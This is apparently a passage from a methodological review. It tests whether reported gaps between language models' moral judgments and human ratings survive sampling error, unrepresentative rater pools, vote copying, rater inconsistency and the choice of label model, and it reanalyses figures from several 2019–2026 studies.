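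An average gap of 0.08 is about what a perfect model would score with 32 answers per dilemma. The 0.05 gap in the most divided group is lower than would be expected from a perfect model, whose gap there would be about 0.10. Even tossing a fair coin 32 times per dilemma would give an average gap of 0.09 there. Votes in this group range from 50/50 to 60/40, so a model would have to split its answers almost exactly 16–16 every time to reach 0.05.

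The model's answers may therefore have been more evenly split than independent draws would be, or the group may not contain what its label suggests. Either way, the 0.05 isn't evidence that the model could predict how people divided on each dilemma, because predicting a 50/50 split every time would score the same.

The choice of settings probably also made the result look better. The researchers tried five settings of a parameter that controls how closely each topic's values follow the overall pattern. The best gave the reported gap of 0.08, and the others gave 0.12 to 0.18 on the same dilemmas. A fairer estimate comes from 300 new dilemmas, where the method reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.11. If these dilemmas also had about 32 votes each, a true gap of about 0.09 on every dilemma would produce a measured gap of 0.11. The method seems to work, but the remaining gap is small enough that noise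 considerably affects its measurement.

### Average moral ratings

Many psychologists ask people to rate actions on a scale instead of choosing a verdict, then compare the average rating with a model's. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues did this with 940 people, 60 situations and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

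Dillion and colleagues conclude that a statistically significant difference between model and human ratings isn't in itself evidence of meaningful misalignment. Across their 144 scenarios, the models' ratings differed significantly from people's. But when the researchers split the human raters into random halves 1,000 times, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points on the nine-point scale, and this difference was statistically significant every time.

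They are right about the test, which asks whether the average absolute difference is greater than zero. Absolute differences can't be negative, so any noise makes their average positive, and with 144 scenarios the result is almost certain to be significant. But this flaw in the test doesn't show that the models' errors are as small as the difference between the halves.

The 0.23 difference between halves gives a noise floor for the models. When n people rate a scenario, the averages of two random halves differ by about 1.6 × SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. The SDs averaged about 1.35 points, so this difference implies about 87 ratings per scenario, a number that Dillion and colleagues don't state. The full panel's average is then off by about 0.115 points, half the difference between halves, and its expected squared error is about 0.02. The table compares this squared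 error with the models' mean squared errors.

| Model | Correlation with human averages | Mean squared error | Share that sampling error explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 1.92 | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not given for all scenarios together | 1.37 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | not given for all scenarios together | 0.57 | 4% |

Sampling error in the human ratings therefore accounts for almost none of GPT-5's typical error of about 1 point (the square root of its mean squared error). The result would be less clear with small panels. With five ratings per scenario, the squared sampling error would be about 0.36, or two fifths of Qwen's measured error of 0.91.

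The models didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate people's ratings. GPT-5's average rating of the older scenarios was almost identical to people's, but only because its overestimates and underestimates canceled out.

These figures also help to reconcile the two studies. With 87 ratings, a model's rating differs significantly from the human average when it is about 0.28 points away. If GPT-5's errors are normally distributed, about 78% of its ratings would miss by more than that, compared with 5% for a perfect model. Grizzard found significant differences in 52 of 60 situations (87%), while chance alone would produce about three. The Ohio State University summary doesn't give the number of raters per situation, so the threshold in that study could be different. Still, both studies suggest errors far larger than sampling error. Their conclusions differ on whether an error of around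 one point on a nine-point scale matters for research, which depends on what the ratings are for.

Grizzard also found that the models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. This pattern is even harder to attribute to noise, because sampling error spreads out human averages, which would make an accurate model look too moderate rather than too extreme.

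His count of distinct scores is weaker evidence. One model used nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57 distinct values. But averages over many people are fractional and rarely coincide, so nearly all would be distinct even if people saw many of the situations as equally bad. The models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, which is better evidence of their lack of detail.

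### Whole distributions of ratings

Besides the repeated sampling described earlier, Dillion and colleagues asked models to forecast the percentage of people who would choose each point on the scale, the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, and a more detailed description that included the distribution's shape and any separate peaks. A hybrid method averaged the stated percentages with the distribution implied by the mean and standard deviation. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human ratings.

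| Way of asking | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Stated percentages | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Detailed description | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

With 87 ratings spread over nine options, even a perfect forecast would score about 0.10 because of sampling error. This minimum is lower for scenarios on which nearly everyone chooses the same end of the scale. GPT-5's best score of 0.27 therefore implies a true distance between 0.17 and 0.27, and its score of 0.54 with repeated sampling implies a true distance of at least 0.44. Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two ways of asking.

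With five raters, a perfect forecast would average about 0.40, which is worse than GPT-5's measured 0.27 with 87 raters.

The models could also predict which scenarios would divide people, though only moderately well. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the observed ones at 0.53. Judging from the study's effect sizes, the observed standard deviations varied by about 0.26 points between scenarios, and sampling error alone would make them vary by roughly 0.10. A perfect forecast of the true standard deviations would then correlate with the observed ones at about 0.92, so sampling error explains little of why GPT-5's correlation was below 1. With five raters per scenario, the ceiling would be about 0.45 and GPT-5's correlation would be about 0.26.

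Dillion and colleagues repeated the exercise on a survey about family values and gender roles in 32 countries, where panels are much larger. With all countries pooled, each question had about 45,000 respondents, and the floor is below 0.01. GPT-4.1's average distance was 0.13 when it stated percentages. In single countries, its distance ranged from 0.15 in India to 0.32 in Taiwan with the method that worked best in each. A perfect forecast for a country with about 1,000 respondents would score around 0.03 on a question with five answer options. The gaps therefore come almost entirely from the model's errors, not sampling error. GPT-4.1 is no longer among the strongest models.

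### Reworded scenarios

Researchers have also proposed sampling error to explain why models do worse on reworded moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in 30 scenarios in ways that altered their meaning, and models then matched human ratings much less well. Dillion and colleagues object that some of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one where someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the new versions more confusing and disagreed more about them, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 points compared with 1.30 for the originals.

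The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the new versions. After Dillion and colleagues adjusted for how confusing people found each scenario, the difference was 0.63. After they also adjusted for how much people disagreed, it was 0.44 and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that unstable human ratings explain much of the gap, but note that disagreement reflects both sampling noise and real controversy.

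Sampling error explains little of the 1.08-point gap. If each scenario had about 87 ratings, the higher standard deviation would raise the average error of the human mean from 0.11 to 0.14 points, which accounts for at most 0.03 of the gap. Even with ten ratings per scenario, the increase would account for at most 0.09. The remaining explanations are that the scenarios were confusing or contested, or that the models misjudged them. The adjusted difference of 0.44 has a 95% interval from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original.

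### Three raters per item

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three raters from a pool of five judged each of 500 short moral questions, such as whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the questions. Two raters agreed with each other 88.1% of the time.

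The models' scores are within about three questions of one another, so their order is not meaningful. It is harder to tell whether they have reached the ceiling, because that depends on how disagreement is distributed across questions. The observed agreement between people would arise if every question had the same minority of about 6%, in which case a perfect model would match the majority of three raters 99% of the time. It would also arise if about a quarter of the questions split the population evenly and everyone agreed on the rest, but a perfect model would then match the majority only 88% of the time.

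The beta-binomial model gives a ceiling in between. Machidon and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755, which corrects for chance agreement and is close to the reliability of a single rater. This implies that a + b is about 0.32, so most questions are close to unanimous. A perfect model would then match the majority about 94% of the time, and another person about 90%. On this estimate, the three models are roughly as good as one more rater and about five points short of the ceiling. But with only three votes per question, we can't rule out that they have already reached it.

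The paper's main claim is that models can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Raters chose the moral principles behind their verdicts from a list, and the researchers measured how much two raters' choices overlapped. On everyday moral questions, the overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Machidon and colleagues also found higher values between two people than between a person and a model for duties (0.27 and 0.24), the status of excuses (0.63 and 0.54) and reasons about justice (0.73 and 0.65).

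Small panels don't distort this comparison as they do a comparison with a majority, because both figures come from comparing one set of choices with another. A model that chose principles as people do would therefore score the same as a person. The remaining uncertainty comes from having about 100 questions per domain, which gives standard errors of roughly three to five points. The three-point difference on duties could easily be chance, while the differences of eight and nine points are about twice their standard errors. All four differences point the same way, so the claim probably holds, but the evidence for the size of the differences is weak.

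There is stronger evidence that the models resemble each other more than people do. On everyday questions, the three leading models' choices of principles overlapped at 0.69, compared with 0.42 for people. This 0.27 difference is far larger than chance would produce with this many questions.

### One small survey

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how small changes in a dilemma affect verdicts. One dilemma asks whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Variations made the benefits of breaking a moral rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Across 22 models and up to 269 dilemmas per variation, most changes made models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose to break the rule. This result doesn't depend on human data, and its confidence intervals mostly exclude zero.

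The comparison with people uses 132 participants and 20 dilemmas. Each participant saw one of the four versions of each dilemma, so if the researchers assigned versions evenly, about 33 people judged each version. The table shows how much more often people chose to break the rule in each variation than in the original, along with the sampling standard error, calculated for dilemmas on which people split evenly.

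| Variation | Average shift among people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Family instead of strangers | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| Explicit benefits | 0.083 | 0.027 |

All three shifts are at least three times their standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain them. The ranking of the shifts is less certain. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that people respond more to family ties and suffering than to explicit benefits, whereas most models respond most to explicit benefits. The largest and smallest human shifts differ by 0.039. Both are measured against the same original version, which cancels out, so the standard error of this difference is also about 0.027. A difference of 1.4 standard errors could easily arise by chance.

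They also report that models that agree with people on the original dilemmas don't necessarily respond to the variations as people do. They tested this by correlating each model's shifts with people's across the 20 dilemmas. For the six models in their main table, each the best match from its provider, the correlations range from −0.12 to 0.61. But with 20 dilemmas, two unrelated sets of numbers correlate more strongly than 0.45 in either direction one time in 20. Only three of the 18 correlations in the table exceed 0.45, and with 22 models and three variations, one or two would probably exceed it by luck.

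Noise in the human shifts lowers these correlations further. The measured shift on a single dilemma has a standard error of about 12 points. If people's true shifts varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 points, even a model that predicted every true shift exactly would correlate with the survey at only about 0.63. OpenHermes, a small open model, scored 0.61 on vivid suffering, so under that assumption it either predicted the true shifts almost perfectly or scored high partly by chance.

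Agreement on the original dilemmas is also uncertain. The researchers classed each dilemma as favoring the rule, favoring the violation or ambiguous, and counted how often a model's class matched people's. GPT-4o-mini matched on 13 of the 20 dilemmas and OpenHermes on seven. With only about 33 votes per dilemma, sampling error can easily change a dilemma's class, so even a perfect model would match on about 17 if the population splits ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. The survey is too small to show whether the two kinds of agreement go together, so it provides little support for the claim that they are separate, though it doesn't contradict it.

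### The studies compared

The table lists each reported gap alongside the gap a perfect model would be expected to show (the floor). The studies don't report these floors, only the split-half difference of 0.23 from which the floor for average ratings follows.

| Study | Raters per item | Reported result | Expected from sampling error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues, council of models, all dilemmas | 32 | Gap of 0.22 | 0.08 | Mostly real, with a true gap of at least 0.12 |
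| Russo and colleagues, most divisive dilemmas | 32 | Gap of 0.30 to 0.34 | 0.10 | Mostly real |
| Russo and colleagues, value profiles, new dilemmas | probably about 32 | Gap of 0.11 | 0.08 | Close to the floor |
| Grizzard's study, from Ohio State University | not given (940 people in all) | Clear gaps in 52 of 60 situations | About 3 of 60 | Real |
| Dillion and colleagues, average ratings | about 87 | Squared error of 0.57 to 1.92 | 0.02 | Almost entirely real |
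| Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's forecast of the ratings | about 87 | Distance of 0.27 | 0.10 | Mostly real |
| Dillion and colleagues, GPT-4.1 on family values, all countries | about 45,000 | Distance of 0.13 | Under 0.01 | Almost entirely real |
| Machidon and colleagues, match with the majority | 3 | 88% to 89% | 88% to 99% for a perfect model | Undecided |
| Machidon and colleagues, overlap in moral principles | 3 | 0.35 with models, 0.42 between people | 0.42 for a model that chooses as people do | Probably real, size uncertain |
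| Sauter and Schirmer, order of the human shifts | about 33 | Largest and smallest differ by 0.039 | Standard error of 0.027 | Could be chance |
| Sauter and Schirmer, correlation of model and human shifts | about 33, on 20 dilemmas | −0.12 to 0.61 | Within ±0.45 for unrelated shifts | Mostly indistinguishable from chance |

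## Errors that come from who the raters are

A noise ceiling calculated from vote counts depends on the assumption that the raters are independent, random draws from the population of interest. If they aren't, adding more raters from the same pool gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Pools that differ from the population

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In group A, 90% would call an act wrong, and in group B, 30% would, so the population splits 60/40. The split in a pool of raters depends on the proportion of raters from each group.

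| Share of the pool from group A | Share of the pool answering "wrong" | Gap from the population |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | −18 points |
| 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 78% | +18 points |

Nobody's opinion differs between the rows, yet the majority verdict in the first is the opposite of the majority verdict in the other two.

Now suppose researchers recruit from the pool with 80% from group A and test a model that predicts the true population split of 60/40.

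| Raters | Model's average squared gap | Part due to sampling error | Part due to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.032 |

With five raters, sampling error and error from the choice of rater pool are about equal, but with 100, nearly all of the error comes from the pool. The unbiased correction for squared error removes only the sampling error, so the perfect model still seems to be off by 18 points. A split-half comparison doesn't reveal the remaining error, because both halves come from the same pool.

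Researchers who know each rater's group and each group's share of the population can average within groups and weight the averages by those shares. In the example, this gives 60% on average. But about a third of random panels of five from this pool contain nobody from group B (0.8⁵ = 33%), so weighting needs larger panels or averages over many items. Weighting also corrects only for traits the researchers recorded.

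There is good evidence that different groups of raters judge differently. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites work on politeness in which raters' demographic traits influenced their labels. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study in which feminist and antiracist activists labeled hate speech differently from each other and from amateurs. In Omar and colleagues' work on chatbot safety, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in every demographic group.

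The raters behind moral datasets are rarely close to a random sample of any public. Reddit voters are the people who opened a thread and chose to reply, and their verdicts come with no record of their age, country or beliefs. Three widely used collections of moral labels rely on 23 trained raters, six trained coders and 654 crowd workers, respectively, all judging English texts.

High agreement within a pool of raters does not show that people outside it would agree. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a study in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programs by how violent they were. Their definitions were strict enough to produce close agreement, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

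### Votes that influence one another

Reddit users may have read earlier verdicts before giving their own. We can't tell from the vote counts alone how much this matters, because copying and real consensus can produce identical data. Suppose every reader privately finds both verdicts equally plausible, but answers "wrong" with probability (w + 1)/(t + 2) after seeing w "wrong" verdicts out of t. After five votes, all six possible counts are equally likely. Independent raters would produce the same pattern if the population splits were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Fitting a beta-binomial model to these votes would suggest near-consensus on many items, although there is none.

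Copying also makes a large vote less informative than it looks. If private opinion divides evenly and a quarter of voters repeat an earlier verdict chosen at random, 32 votes are about as informative as 18 independent ones. If half of voters do so, 32 votes are about as informative as eight. For a perfect model that also gives 32 answers, the expected gap on such a dilemma rises from 0.10 to about 0.12 when a quarter of voters copy and 0.16 when half do. The gaps of 0.30 or more that Russo and colleagues measured on their most divisive dilemmas would still be mostly real, but a gap of 0.11 would no longer be evidence of model error.

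Of the four problems in this section, this is the one whose effect on real moral votes is least certain in size, because the datasets record verdicts but not what each voter had read. Researchers could measure the effect by asking readers of the same forum for private verdicts on the same posts.

### The same raters on many items

Some people call acts wrong more readily than others do, and these leanings don't cancel out when the same few people judge every item. If the leanings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the same five people judge every item, the average share of "wrong" verdicts is typically off by 10/√5, or 4.5 points, whether there are 400 items or 40,000. With five new people for each of 400 items, leanings contribute only about 0.2 points. The unbiased correction for squared error is still right on average over all the panels that researchers might have hired,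 but any single study can be well off because every item shares the errors of the same panel.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) describes the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which 23 trained raters marked which moral values 35,108 tweets express, with three or four raters on most tweets. The average rater labeled about a seventh of the tweets, and a few raters covered most of the collection. Some groups of raters had few or no tweets in common. If one of these groups applies a label more often than another, it may be more sensitive to that value, or it may have received more tweets that express it, and we can't tell which from the labels.

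If the dataset includes rater identifiers, resampling raters together with all their verdicts, as Pandita and colleagues do, gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from sampling raters. It doesn't correct for bias when the five people sampled are unrepresentative.

### Careless answers and self-contradiction

People misread questions, get tired and click the wrong button. Suppose each rater gives the opposite of their real verdict 10% of the time. A unanimous population then looks split 90/10, a 90/10 population looks split 82/18, and an evenly divided population still looks evenly divided. Careless answers therefore make people seem more divided than they are, and make a model that predicts the true split seem overconfident. Adding raters does not reduce the 8-point error on the 90/10 item.

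Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, practice rounds and small pilot studies to reduce such errors. To measure the errors that remain, researchers must ask the same person the same question twice. *Consistency is Key (2023)* found that language technology researchers very rarely report how well raters agree with themselves, although medical researchers often do.

Gordon and colleagues use repeated questions to remove this kind of noise from the votes. They aim to recover each rater's *primary label*, meaning the one that person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers. For two verdicts, their disagreement deconvolution works as follows:

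1. Find r, the rate at which raters contradict themselves when they see an item again.
2. Convert r into f, the chance that a single answer differs from the rater's primary label. A contradiction means that exactly one of two answers flipped, so r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
3. Correct the observed share v of each verdict to (v − f)/(1 − 2f), replacing negative values with zero.
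4. Draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the model against them.

They applied this to 1.8 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a dataset with 100,696 repeated ratings. Because people waver more on contested comments, they estimated f separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. Among comments with 55–60% on one side, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is 17.6%. By the formula, a 6–4 vote becomes 65/35. (The worked example in the paper prints 54% and 28%, with 18% set aside as noise, which comes to nearly the same split once the 18% is dropped.)

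Correcting for raters' self-contradiction made a modest difference on the toxicity data. Gordon and colleagues scored a predictor that always gives the raters' majority verdict, using ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The predictor scores 1 against the majority verdicts by construction, but it scored 0.697 against the individual ratings and 0.734 against the estimated primary labels. So self-contradiction accounts for about an eighth of the shortfall, and disagreement between people accounts for the rest. The correction closed a larger share of the shortfall for ratings of how credible news articles are, where accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.6%. But that dataset had no repeated ratings, and the substitute method Gordon and colleagues used there overestimated the score on the toxicity data (0.806 instead of 0.734).

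They also checked the method on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, treating each person's most common answer as their true one. Deconvolution closed 27% of the gap between the original accuracy score and the score on those answers, and 36% of the gap for ROC AUC.

The method makes estimates from small panels noisier, because dividing by 1 − 2f magnifies the sampling error along with the split. At f = 17.6%, researchers need about 2.4 times as many raters to estimate the corrected share as precisely as the raw one. A 4–1 vote becomes 96/4 at that rate, so a single dissenting vote nearly disappears, whether the rater was careless or held a view shared by a fifth of the population. Inoshita's step for removing careless votes, which lowered the estimated floors on emotion labels, carries a similar risk of discarding real disagreement.

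Inconsistent answers may not be errors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person who answers differently on two days may find both answers acceptable, and someone torn over a moral dilemma isn't being careless. If the population split means the verdicts people would give when asked once, it should include this wavering, and deconvolution estimates a different quantity.

### One true label, or a distribution of opinions

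Researchers have modeled disagreement in two ways that give different answers from the same votes. The older tradition goes back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to recover patients' true responses from conflicting records. In their model, each item has one hidden true label. Each rater has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, for the answers they give when the truth is one thing or another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption, which is that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. The probability that the true label of item i is k is then

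P(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

where πₖ is how common label k is overall and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the chance that rater j gives the answer yᵢⱼ when the truth is k. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters' error rates until both settle.

A true-label model estimates the probability that a label is correct, which can differ greatly from the share of the population that would choose it. Suppose 100 raters vote 60–40 for "wrong", and the model assumes that the two labels are equally common and that every rater is right 60% of the time. The odds in favor of "wrong" are then (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, so the model's probability is nearly 100% although the vote share is 60%. With more raters, the model's probability approaches 100%, while the vote share approaches the population split.

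A single label per item can't show how opinions are distributed, whether it comes from a Dawid–Skene model or a majority vote. Kohli measured the effect of training on majority votes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. Models trained on majority verdicts ranked items by human disagreement with a correlation of 0.487, compared with 0.643 for models trained on all 100 votes. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the majority verdict to the other options on every item, reached at most 0.489 across five strengths. It makes the model less confident on every item but adds no information about which items divide people.

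Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) call the newer approach perspectivism and argue against removing disagreement from data. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the assumption that a single ground truth exists. Some models fall in between. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes one, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate true label for each demographic group. In the two-group example, it would return "wrong" for group A and "acceptable" for group B, keeping the disagreement between groups and treating the disagreement within them as error.

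Kraus and Kroll suggest treating disagreement as error for questions like how often a name appears in a document, and as information when raters have to draw on their own beliefs, as when they identify sexist language. "Is this act wrong?" clearly belongs to the second type. "Does this tweet appeal to loyalty?" is harder to classify because it is about the text, not the rater's own morals.

### Models that outrank most raters

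Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a version of the Dawid–Skene model to that last kind of question. They used more than 250,000 labels on about 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, covering care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They treated each language model as another rater and ranked all raters by how well their labels matched the estimated truth. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually ranked in the top quarter. Exceptions included fairness in the Reddit comments, where DeepSeek and Llama ranked in the lower half.

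The ranking is coarse for the Reddit comments, since only six people coded them. Each model also counts as a rater, so its labels help determine the truth it is scored against. On most of the tweets, one model supplies a fifth or a quarter of the labels. People are also scored against a truth that their own labels helped determine, so this overlap affects the accuracy scores more than the ranks.

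People and models differed most in missed labels. According to the fitted truth, people missed 52.7% of the moral values that were present, on average, and the models missed 19.4%. People marked absent values less often than the models did (10.1% against 16.1%). Skorski and Landowska conclude that people overlook moral content. An independent expert checked some posts on which a model found much more moral content than the raters did, and sided with the model in most cases. But one expert's judgment of selected posts is weak evidence, and a true-label model can't distinguish a rater who overlooks loyalty from one who requires a clearer sign of it.

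We should also expect a good predictor of the consensus to outrank most individuals. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrates this by simulating two noisy raters. The raters labeled items with the same underlying probabilities, each labeled half of the training data, and a simple classifier learned from their labels. On new items, the classifier agreed with the raters at an F1 of 0.67, while the raters agreed with each other at 0.58. The classifier learned the tendency the raters share and left out their random errors.

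The classifier's advantage grew when Richie and colleagues gave the two raters different thresholds, because the classifier settled on a threshold between theirs. It shrank when they hid a variable that the raters used. The classifier still did better in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings, and the exceptions all involved a hidden variable, usually with random noise added to the classifier's answers.

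These results confirm that a model can exceed the agreement between raters, but doing so provides little information about the population. In the simulation with different thresholds, the classifier does well by finding a middle position between two raters, and it would do equally well if both raters came from group A.

### Whether the disagreement lasts

If disagreement were error around one true answer, many ratings of the same item should form a single cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this by asking 50 people per pair of sentences to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

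In one study, researchers set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. On 20% of the pairs, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. The extra clusters also usually improved predictions of the held-out ratings, which random errors would not do. Most pairs showed one cluster, so the evidence supports lasting disagreement on only a minority of pairs.

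Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they saw only two words, 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring.

The experiment's questions were about inference, not morality, and the held-out ratings came from the same pool of Mechanical Turk workers in English-speaking countries. The results show that the clusters are stable within that pool, but people elsewhere might divide in different proportions.

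Ren and colleagues provide evidence from moral labels. They trained a classifier to predict how each of the 23 raters would label the tweets that Skorski and Landowska treat as having true labels. The classifier combines BERT, which processes the tweet, with a layer for each rater. In the simple version, each rater has three numbers that make the labels "virtue", "vice" and "absent" more or less likely. In the larger version, each rater has a full set of weights.

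| Classifier | Average F1 on individual raters' labels |
|---|---|
| BERT, same prediction for every rater | 62.6 |
| Three adjustments per rater | 66.8 |
| Full set of weights per rater | 72.8 |

The tests used tweets the classifier hadn't seen, so pure carelessness can't explain the gain. The raters differ in ways that carry over from one tweet to the next. The improvement was largest for purity (56.3 to 72.9) and authority (57.3 to 71.3), where raters agreed less than on care and fairness. Much of the difference seems to be in how readily raters use a label, since replacing the three learned adjustments with each rater's label frequencies worked about as well. Two raters leaned toward "absent" for both care and fairness. A Dawid–Skene model would probably estimate a high rate of missed labels for them.

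It's less clear that these habits come from moral views. Ren and colleagues had no information about the raters' politics or backgrounds, and two people with the same values could read the instructions differently.

The larger version also did worse than ordinary BERT at predicting the tweets' combined labels. Ren and colleagues made each combined prediction by averaging the predictions for all 23 raters, including raters who had never seen tweets on that topic. Even if that average were accurate, it would be the split among those 23 people. Estimating a population's split this way would require representative raters, and enough of them to cover the population's main groups.
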